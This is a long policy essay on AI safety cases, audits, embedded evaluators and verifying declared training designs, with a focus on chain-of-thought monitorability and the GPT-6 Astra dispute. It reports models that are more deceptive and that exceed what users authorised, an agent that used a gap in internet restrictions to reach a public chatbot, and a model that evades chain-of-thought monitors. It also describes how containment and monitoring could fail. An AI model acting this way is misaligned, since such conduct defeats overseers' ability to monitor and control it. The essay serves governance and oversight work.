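1. The scope describes the system and its use. Anyone with a free account can use the model through the company's servers, and an AI assistant reports suspected misuse to staff. The case allows for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. Beyond that, the developer must write a new case.
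2. The main claim is that the chance of the model causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million per year.
3. The argument is that the model couldn't cause such harm even if it tried. The developer divides this into smaller claims, each about a particular dangerous ability that the model lacks.
4. The evidence includes test results, consultations with experts on which abilities would be dangerous, reports from outside testers, and a forecast of later improvements.
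5. A reviewer checks whether the smaller claims together establish the main one and whether the evidence supports each of them. The reviewer also repeats a selection of the tests.

Nobody could establish the figure in the main claim from experience, because by the usual statistical rule, supporting it with 95% confidence would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and expect early cases to make vaguer claims or to rely on capability thresholds. A developer relying on the thresholds in its own safety framework would have to show that its model is below them and explain why a model below them is safe enough.

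The argument that a model is unable to cause harm no longer covers every danger, because OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity. Buhl and colleagues list three alternatives. A developer could argue that its safeguards would stop the model from causing harm, that the model can be trusted not to cause it, or that other AI systems have verified that it won't. In 2024 there were no well-established methods for supporting any of these arguments, and test results can undermine them. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed what users had authorised.

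A reviewer should examine the design decisions that a company's safety argument depends on. If the company argues that a monitor would catch misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, the reviewer should examine the architecture and what the graders saw during training. If the company argues that the model cannot reach the internet, those decisions matter less, and the reviewer should concentrate on the network and the model's tools.

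### Safety cases or specific rules

A regulator could instead specify the tests and safeguards that every developer must use. Buhl and colleagues compare the two approaches:

| | Specific rules | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | May lock in outdated practices and give developers little reason to improve on them | Developers can choose methods that suit a new system |
| Who works out what is safe enough | The regulator | The developer |
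| Cost to the developer | Usually lower, with more legal certainty | Usually higher |
| Cost to the regulator | High to write and update, low to check | Possibly lower to set up, high to review |
| Regulator's discretion | Small, so outsiders can easily see whether enforcement is consistent | Large, and outsiders may find decisions hard to scrutinise |
| Typical failure | A developer finds a loophole | A weak case passes a subjective review |

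Buhl and colleagues conclude that safety cases suit frontier AI better than specific rules do. Experts are unsure which precise precautions would make a model safe enough, developers have most of the expertise, and the few developers can afford the cost. The last reason may not hold for long if the number of very large models grows as projected. Buhl and colleagues would still keep specific rules for dangers that people understand better. When a precaution has worked well on frontier models, a regulator could make it compulsory for later models of similar ability.

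Even in older industries, few studies have tested whether safety cases work, though practitioners mostly consider them effective. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) still describe the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as nascent. The argument for using them therefore depends more on the weakness of the rules a regulator could write today than on any record of success.

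### OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning runs, covering alignment training, containment and monitoring. A safety case for a training run would have to address all three. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports these practices:

- For alignment training, developers should check the training data with AI agents and by hand. They should avoid rewarding models that cheat and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.
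- For containment, developers should have models from frontier training runs attack the sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and the systems around them, after a safety analysis. They should test every service a model could reach during training, including stored copies of web pages.
- For monitoring, developers should watch agents' actions live, alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it causes harm. They should store transcripts so that nobody can alter them, and automated graders should not see the chain of thought.

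Some of these practices would give a reviewer specific claims to check. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its systems raised a concern. Staff would then be expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A reviewer could stage a fake break-in and time the response. The reviewer might also object that an hour is a long time for an agent that can attack computer systems, which is a good reason for the automatic pause in the September guidelines. OpenAI estimated that this kind of monitoring added 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers.

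In September, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The practices were still recommendations then, though OpenAI was working on a framework to codify them. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases alongside its safety reviews for each stage, but the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee that oversee its decisions are both part of OpenAI.

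OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a similar duty for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to exceed an agreed level of capability. At the first such level, the criteria would focus on how well people can monitor the model. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might play, so the companies could end up judging their own proof.

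In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz isn't sure the September practices would be enough, but thinks a company that fully implemented them would be far ahead of current practice. That seems fair. Most of the practices address failures OpenAI had already experienced, so they are better suited to preventing those failures than new ones.

### A trial of a short list

If developers chose every topic themselves, a regulator would find their answers hard to compare. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) proposed five indicators that every frontier developer would report. They checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three companies received the same mark on each indicator.

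| Indicator | What the developer would provide | Disclosure at each company |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw chains of thought and relevant architecture details, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | An average score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the reasoning | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests of whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning | Partial |
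| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with actions alone | Full |

A chain of thought can mislead in different ways, so checking its faithfulness takes several tests. A tester can put a hint in a question and see whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. The tester can change or remove part of the reasoning to see whether the model needed that part. The tester can also reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording may have carried hidden information.

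Davies wrote an earlier version of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* with Oliver Guest for a conference in July. That version listed four indicators and treated outside access as a separate request. The November version lists five, the first of which combines outside access with details of the architecture, partly because of looped models.

Davies and Bearman started with 21 candidates and scored each from 1 to 5 on five criteria: how informative it is, whether there is a way to measure it, whether outsiders can verify it, how easily developers can collect it, and how likely they are to agree to disclose it. They grouped the candidates under five conditions that monitoring depends on and generally chose the highest scorer for each. About ten researchers commented on the leading candidates. The scoring guide defines only the lowest and highest marks, so small differences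 between scores mean little.

The audit found that at least one leading developer had reported each indicator, but none had reported all five. Davies and Bearman take this as evidence that developers could report all five. However, four of the five were only partly reported, which weakens this evidence. A "partial" mark can mean that a company tested a single subject or released a summary instead of the raw text. Even on uplift, the companies used different tasks and measures, so a regulator couldn't rank the companies. A regulator could prescribe a common test, but Davies and Bearman chose not to propose one, partly because developers might then train their models to do well on it.

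The list also omits whether the developer rewards or penalises the chain of thought itself. Davies and Bearman call this the best-documented cause of obfuscated reasoning and give it full marks for informativeness, but it scores only 12 out of 25 overall, mainly because outsiders can't verify it and companies consider it highly sensitive. A regulator with a legal right to training records could give it full marks for verification and leave out companies' willingness to disclose, which would bring the score to 14 out of 20. That is still lower than the rewording test's 17, but a regulator that wanted a developer to fix its training would need to know the cause of a bad result as well as the result.

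Disclosure doesn't guarantee improvement either. OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra and released the model anyway.

### What a developer leaves out

A developer that writes its own safety case also decides what it covers. OpenAI's September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, covers released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. If an employee misused an internal model to plan a cyberattack, apparently neither document would apply, although OpenAI's November review process also covers internal use. Each limit may be sensible alone, but a reviewer would have to read the documents together to notice the gap.

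Omissions are harder to find than errors. In September, one of OpenAI's agents used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. Suppose a safety case had listed the routes to the internet that staff had tested and reported that all of them were closed. Every statement in it could have been true, and a reviewer would have found the gap only by thinking of a route that wasn't on the list.

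Safety cases have failed even in aviation. In 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The manufacturer had drawn up a safety case in the preceding years, but a 2009 official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had treated it as paperwork and assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Buhl and colleagues cite his review to support their warning that safety cases can suffer badly from errors and confirmation bias without a capable reviewer. AI developers don't have decades of safe operation behind them, but they could make a similar mistake by assuming a new model is safe because the last one caused no trouble.

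This approach may also make it harder for a regulator to become a capable reviewer. Officials who write rules have to learn which precautions work. If they only judge what companies submit, they may come to rely on those companies for knowledge of the field. Buhl and colleagues suggest paying higher salaries to attract experts, and starting with a review body that only gives advice and gains the power to make decisions after some practice.

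They also recommend published guidance for reviewers, which is common in other industries that use safety cases. Under such guidance, a reviewer assessing an argument about containment might ask how the developer searched for escape routes it had not already thought of. Outsiders could use the same guidance to judge whether the regulator had done its job. However, guidance describes known mistakes, and companies will learn to write cases that only appear to avoid them.

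A "risk case" is more promising for finding omissions. An independent team argues that the system is dangerous, and the regulator reads its argument alongside the developer's. Buhl and colleagues credit Clymer and others with proposing the idea in 2024. In the example about internet access, the team would succeed by finding a route that the developer had missed. OpenAI already uses teams of its strongest models to look for such routes, so an outside team would have methods to copy.

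The outside team would need nearly as much access to the system as the developer has. It would also have a reason to exaggerate, since its job is to argue one side. The regulator would still have to decide who was right, but that is easier than finding every omission alone. If a developer claims that its model cannot reach the internet and the team shows that it can, an official needs little expertise to see that the claim is false.

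A regulator can also compare developers' answers. If four companies explain how they keep graders from seeing the chain of thought and a fifth doesn't mention the issue, the regulator can ask the fifth whether its graders see the chain of thought.

### Fixed questions and an open one

Of the six tests, a developer's own account does well mostly on those where training compute does poorly. It can address the specific ways a model might cause harm, and it stays useful as methods change because the developer can name new decisions. But an outsider can't check most of the account without access to the company's records, and a developer can hide a worrying decision by leaving it out. Reviews are also expensive, so a regulator would still need a trigger that keeps harmless systems out of review.

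Buhl and colleagues advise developers to sketch the safety case when they plan a training run and to keep updating it after release. Nuclear regulators often comment on early drafts. An AI regulator that saw a draft before training could question the reward while it was still easy to change.

The best arrangement would combine a few compulsory questions with an open one. Every developer above the trigger would report its model's opaque serial depth, the latest event that can affect a reward, and any reward that depends on the chain of thought. The developer would also name perhaps five other decisions its safety argument depends on. For each, it would describe the main alternative it rejected and say what result would show it had chosen badly.

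A developer would need a reason to answer the open question honestly, and the regulator could provide one by adapting how EASA treats an applicant's record. If a decision the developer hadn't named later contributed to a serious incident, the regulator would lower the developer's rating and examine its next model more closely. This penalty would come only after the harm had occurred.

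## Checking that the declared design is the one that was built

A developer may give a regulator a false answer, by mistake or on purpose. Nuclear inspectors can measure a finished plant against criteria that both sides agreed before construction. An inspector can learn much less from a finished AI model, because most design decisions leave no trace in it that an outsider can read. Evidence of those decisions is in the machines that trained the model, the developer's files and the memories of its staff.

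Suppose a developer makes these declarations about an invented model:

- Training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- The model is a transformer with 60 layers and uses each layer once per token.
- During reinforcement learning, automatic tests decided the reward and no grader saw the chain of thought.
- The training data contains no papers on making viruses more dangerous.

An inspector could check the statement about compute largely from invoices and electricity bills, but would need the company's own files for the others.

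### Training compute

Regulators currently take compute figures on trust. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (April 2026) found that neither the EU's threshold regime nor the American one had an independent technical way to verify reported compute, and that officials could not confirm that a developer had disclosed every relevant training run. The American regime here is the revoked executive order, not the state laws.

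An inspector could still learn a good deal from existing records. If the developer rented its chips, the cloud provider will have logged the type of chip, the hours and the power drawn. The example run would appear as about 3.5 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. These logs are good evidence because they come from another company, although some of the largest cloud providers also invest in AI developers. They don't rule out further training with another provider or in the developer's own data centre.

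In the developer's own data centre, the inspector could count the chips, read the purchase records and compare the electricity bill with the declared run. A site with 10,000 H100s draws roughly 10 megawatts, so the example run would use about 3,500 megawatt-hours over 15 days. The developer would need to explain a bill for ten times as much. But the declared compute assumes the chips ran at half their peak speed. At 80% of peak, the chips would have performed just over 10²⁵ FLOP on roughly the same electricity, which is above the EU threshold. The bill can therefore confirm the run's approximate size, but not whether it exceeded the threshold.

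Electricity use also doesn't show what the chips were doing, since a climate simulation can draw as much power as a training run. Software that measures power, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested this software against developers who try to disguise their work.

A harder problem is finding computers that the developer didn't declare. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) sorts the verification measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements by purpose: stopping monitored data centres from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored data centres, and finding chips that already exist elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first if dangerous models need less compute, because a small data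 centre looks much like any other building. Tracking new chips should remain feasible for longer, since only a few companies can make them.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has located the data centres housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI searched only for large sites, and it traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts. At half speed, a site of that size could reach the EU threshold in a little over three weeks, and one a tenth as large could reach it in under eight months. A developer could also split a training run among several sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

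A domestic regulator has an easier task than a treaty inspector. It knows which companies it is dealing with and, if it has the legal power, can order them to list every data centre and cloud account. It can then compare the list with their spending, since a company that hid a large training run would also have to hide the payments for it.

### Architecture

To confirm the architecture, an inspector would read the configuration file, which gives the number and size of the layers, and the code that runs the model. The file of trained parameters isn't enough, because a looped transformer can have the same parameters as a model that uses each layer once. The inspector would have to check whether the code sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one.

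This would show what the inspected code does, but the company might be running different code. The inspector could give the same secret prompts to the inspected model and the live service, then compare the probabilities they assign to each next token. Close agreement would be strong evidence that the service runs the inspected model. The comparison wouldn't cover research prototypes. The company could also increase the number of loops the next day, but repeating the comparison without notice would reduce that risk.

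Even unusually open companies may refuse to show outsiders their models' architecture. In October, Anthropic gave staff from METR access similar to that of its own risk team. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR*, Anthropic's employees can share almost everything with them except user data, legal information and details of the models' architecture.

### Confirming depth without seeing the architecture

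Redwood Research's proposal for opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation without a readable step, is meant for this situation. An evaluator could carry it out as follows:

1. The company calculates the depth itself and publishes its method. The calculation isn't difficult. Sheffield and colleagues say that existing consumer AI models can produce a reasonably close upper limit from the definition and the details of an architecture.
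2. The company applies the same method to an open model. The evaluator repeats that calculation to confirm that the method is sound.
3. The evaluator separately interviews people who designed the model, people who run it for customers and people who build its monitors. Useful questions are whether any internal state returns to an earlier layer, how many loops the company allows, and whether agents share memories that aren't text.
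4. Any employee can tell the evaluator in confidence that a published figure is false.

Redwood Research says that interviews and a channel of this kind "could be sufficient". That seems right for a large discrepancy. If a company declared the depth of an ordinary transformer for a model that used latent reasoning, many engineers would know, because such a model needs different software for training and running. The company would have to persuade all of them to lie or keep quiet. Interviews would be much less reliable for detecting that a model used its layers twice instead of once, especially if only a small team knew.

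The absence of complaints is evidence only if employees understand the architecture, know about the channel and trust it. There is reason to doubt that they would trust it. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak.

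In November, OpenAI agreed terms with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee could hardly use that route to report a false statement by OpenAI. A regulator would do better to run the reporting channel itself, with legal protection for anyone who uses it. It could also send an official to read the configuration file on the company's premises, which would be stronger evidence than any number of interviews.

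### The training signal

An inspector could read the reward code to see whether the chain of thought is one of its inputs. The inspector could then check whether the developer used this code by rescoring a random sample of attempts from the run's logs and comparing the results with the recorded scores. If an undeclared grader had scored 5% of the attempts, a sample of 60 would include at least one of these about 95% of the time. The inspector would notice the undeclared grader only if its scores differed from those of the declared code.

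This check works best when automatic tests decide the reward, because they should give the same score each time. A language model grader may give the same attempt different scores, so small differences would prove little. The inspector would also need the logs of any specialist models whose output the developer used for distillation.

There may be too much material for people to read. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Rescoring a random sample is more manageable because the inspector doesn't have to understand every attempt.

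Even a perfect match would show only how the developer rewarded the model, not what the model learned. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. An inspector could compare versions of the model saved during training to see which bad behaviours became more common, which would help to identify the rewards responsible.

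### Training data

It is especially hard to prove that certain material is absent from the data. If an inspector read a random sample of 10,000 documents and found no forbidden papers, the inspector could be 95% confident, by the usual statistical rule, that such papers made up less than 0.03% of the data. But 15 trillion tokens, in documents of 1,000 tokens each, would make 15 billion documents, so the data could still contain up to about 4.5 million forbidden papers.

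An automated search of the whole dataset would find rare papers more efficiently, though it might miss translations and paraphrases. The filtering records would show what the developer tried to remove. None of this would prove that the developer trained the model on the dataset it handed over.

Researchers have proposed a way to make that connection, called proof-of-learning. The developer regularly saves the model's parameters during training and records which data it used between saves. An inspector chooses a stretch of training, repeats it, and checks whether the parameters come out nearly the same. Repeating 1% of the example run would take the original 10,000 chips about three and a half hours. The last saved parameters must also match the released model, because otherwise the developer could have trained it on the forbidden papers after the last save.

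Proof-of-learning could also support claims about compute, because each stretch of training requires a known number of operations. Reinforcement learning would be harder to repeat, since the model generates many of its own examples and may interact with outside software. Researchers have not yet produced an efficient version of proof-of-learning that is provably secure against cheating.

### Which mechanisms exist

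Ansari rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms by how close they are to use. These are the most relevant to an inspector:

| Mechanism | What it could establish | State in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud usage and billing records | Chip-hours used by each customer | Available now |
| Physical inspection | Which chips are on a site | Available now |
| Timed signals between a chip and known locations | Roughly where the chip is | Needs engineering but no basic research |
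| Tamper-resistant counters on chips | How many operations each chip performed | A design, with no working prototype |
| Secure areas on chips | Facts about a run, such as its total compute, without revealing the code | Available on single chips but not for a whole frontier run |
| Proof-of-learning | Whether a run followed the declared steps | Needs more research |
| A cryptographic lock that several parties must open | Whether everyone approved a run before it began | Speculative, with no prototype |

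The H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and someone who controls the chip's firmware could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take between 18 months and four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread. For the next several years, therefore, an AI inspector would mostly have to rely on documents, site visits, samples and interviews.

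### What level of assurance an auditor can give

Government officials or private auditors could do this work. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. At AAL-1, the best existing practice as of January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

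AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. Only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. AAL-4 would require short-notice inspections, continuous monitoring and even destructive tests on samples of hardware. Until then, an audit can find errors and careless falsehoods but may miss a well-organised fraud. This limitation is serious, but less so for claims about architecture, because many engineers would have to keep quiet about the fraud.

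Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to lapse when those conditions change. For example, an auditor might confirm in March that no grader sees the chain of thought, but the company could install a new grader in April.

### What the law and the White House accord require

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The scope of these audits will determine whether they confirm any design decisions. If an auditor checked only whether a company had followed its published safety framework, the company could pass without anyone opening the configuration file. Annual audits may also be too infrequent, since developers may release several models between them.

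California's register of auditors deals with who may do the work. A register makes it easier for the public to see who the auditors are, and for a state to exclude those who perform badly. Being listed is little evidence of competence unless auditors have to demonstrate it before joining. Brundage and colleagues would go further and create a body that supervises auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. They model it on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

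The only federal-level arrangement is a voluntary promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Each company can still choose its auditor and negotiate what the auditor will see. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its new pilot assessments, one of which lasts six weeks, as support for its commitments under the accord.

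### Evaluators inside the companies

Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like that of employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. In October and November, both companies announced arrangements with outside teams:

| Team | Company | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
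| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with company equipment and internal tools |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether training encourages it | Six people for four months |
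| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR's access had begun. METR will publish the results, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Because this access is broad, it is closer to AAL-2 than the OpenAI pilots are, even though it reportedly excludes the architecture.

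OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16. Its terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's team members, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and doesn't allow Transluce to publish results about models used only internally. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

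These limits matter more for some declarations than for others. Apollo's team will see relevant training data, saved versions of models and records of changes OpenAI made during training, which should be enough to test parts of a declaration about the training signal. None of the announced assignments includes verifying the size of a training run or a model's opaque serial depth. Mowshowitz also objects, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that none of the four teams will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He still considers the teams credible and the pilots better than nothing, which seems fair for a first attempt.

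Money may compromise an evaluator's independence. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, and METR relies on donations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, which is owned by the consultancy Accenture. Rzeczpospolita's *Firma, która kontroluje Anthopic, jest od niego podwójnie zależna* questions whether Faculty can act against the interests of a company that pays it and also works with its owner. Brundage and colleagues suggest compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. A regulator could also collect a fee from every developer and appoint the auditors itself.

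### Trade secrets and security

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit what outsiders see. Information about training could help a competitor or an attacker, and each additional person with access could leak it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators might take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. But employees may speak less freely in front of a colleague, and an evaluator who sees only one company can't compare its answers with another's.

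An inspector may need the very material that a company most wants to protect. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had analysed about 11 weeks of internal data, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what caused the acceleration could help others speed up too.

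McCandlish's argument is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but a weaker reason to keep them from a regulator that must protect confidential information. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise material that is too sensitive to show even to them, although the auditor would then have to trust the summary. The public could read a redacted report, while the full version went to the company's board and, in some cases, the regulator.

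Evaluators also need the right to say what they couldn't establish. Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affected its conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement. The rule about interviews is stricter. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

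Before training, a developer could give the regulator a cryptographic hash of its configuration file, reward code and data records. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the files. Nobody can practically reconstruct the files from it, so the developer wouldn't have to reveal any secrets at first. If the regulator later demanded the originals, perhaps after an accident, it could use the hash to check that the developer hadn't rewritten them. The hash wouldn't prove that the files described the real training run, so the inspector would still need to rescore attempts or repeat part of the training.

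## How far experts agree, and the dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Before an inspector can check a declared design, somebody has to decide what developers must declare or avoid, and experts who share the same worry often disagree about that. In July 2025, 41 researchers published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper asking developers to consider how their design decisions affect people's ability to read a model's reasoning. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute, and research groups such as METR and Redwood Research. Four more experts endorsed the paper, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. Fourteen months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and several of the 41 publicly disagreed about how worrying its design was.

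### What the 41 authors asked for

The paper recommends that developers create tests of monitorability, publish the results in their models' system cards, and use them when deciding what to train and release. For example, a developer might hesitate to use an architecture that lacks a readable chain of thought and, if it released such a model anyway, explain the decision in the system card. If monitorability fell during training, the developer might go back to an earlier saved version of the model. It might also accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

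None of the recommendations forbids an architecture. The paper warns that firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could rule out better safety methods. Its authors wrote as individuals, so it doesn't commit their employers to anything. A company could follow every recommendation and still release a model that was much harder to monitor, provided it measured the loss and explained its decision.

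An older survey found similarly broad agreement. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and his co-authors invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, and 51 replied. On average they agreed with every statement, and 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and commission outside audits. The survey predates reasoning models, and people who declined to take part may have been less enthusiastic. The statements were also general enough that two people could support outside audits while disagreeing about what the auditor should see and who should be able to stop a release.

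Developers acted on some of the 2025 recommendations. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of tests. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that this kind of reporting becomes a filing to the AI Office under the EU's code of practice.

### From the leak to GPT-6.2 Astra

In the week of Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth", another name for looping, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a round-up of the dispute on the forum LessWrong, quotes the article as saying that models built this way reveal less of their thinking, but that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem with Astra.

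Many readers saw the news as a disaster. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the 41, wrote that it might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. Others were more worried about the precedent than about Astra. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* that several experts feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow their models' reasoning at all.

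Some coverage made the technique sound more drastic than it was. Astra still writes out a chain of thought for hard problems. Kahn wrote that a looped transformer's only readable output is its final answer, which would be true if the model did all its reasoning in loops.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied about four hours after the story appeared. He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that monitorability was getting worse but said changes to the architecture were not the cause. He also said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race towards models that nobody could monitor.

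OpenAI released Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol overall. The overview doesn't mention loops.

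Three days later, Pachocki (2026) published an essay, *An Alien Mind*. According to *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, he wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming less effective and that enforcing formal safety limits would require international coordination.

The employees OpenAI dismissed around the start of October, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had co-written the 2025 paper before joining the company. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, but Balesni said the three had been pushing inside the company for industry-wide commitments on monitorability. In a joint letter quoted by Understanding AI, they wrote that companies that still rely on monitorability for safety should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further.

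Monitorability then fell again. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. In September, OpenAI had promised not to accept a decline in monitorability beyond "a limit" without new ways to show that its models were aligned. It didn't say what the limit was, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra came close to it.

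### What OpenAI confirmed and what critics inferred

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than Sol's | OpenAI's own tests |
| Astra uses some loops | An unnamed source, and OpenAI researchers who said the company had limited their use |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement |
| The loops caused much of the decline | Critics' inference, which OpenAI disputes |
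| Astra does most of its reasoning out of sight | A fear that OpenAI denied and some critics withdrew |
| Later models will use many more loops | A prediction |

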